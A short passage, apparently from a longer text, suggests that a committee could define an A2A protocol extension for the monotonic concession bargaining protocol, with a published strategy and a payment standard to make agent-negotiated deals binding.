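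A committee could add a bargaining rule without replacing these standards. A2A allows extensions, so the committee could write one that defines the offers and concessions of the monotonic concession protocol, and publish a strategy to go with it. The agents would negotiate directly, and a payment standard could help make the deal binding. Companies would still have to agree on which extension to use.
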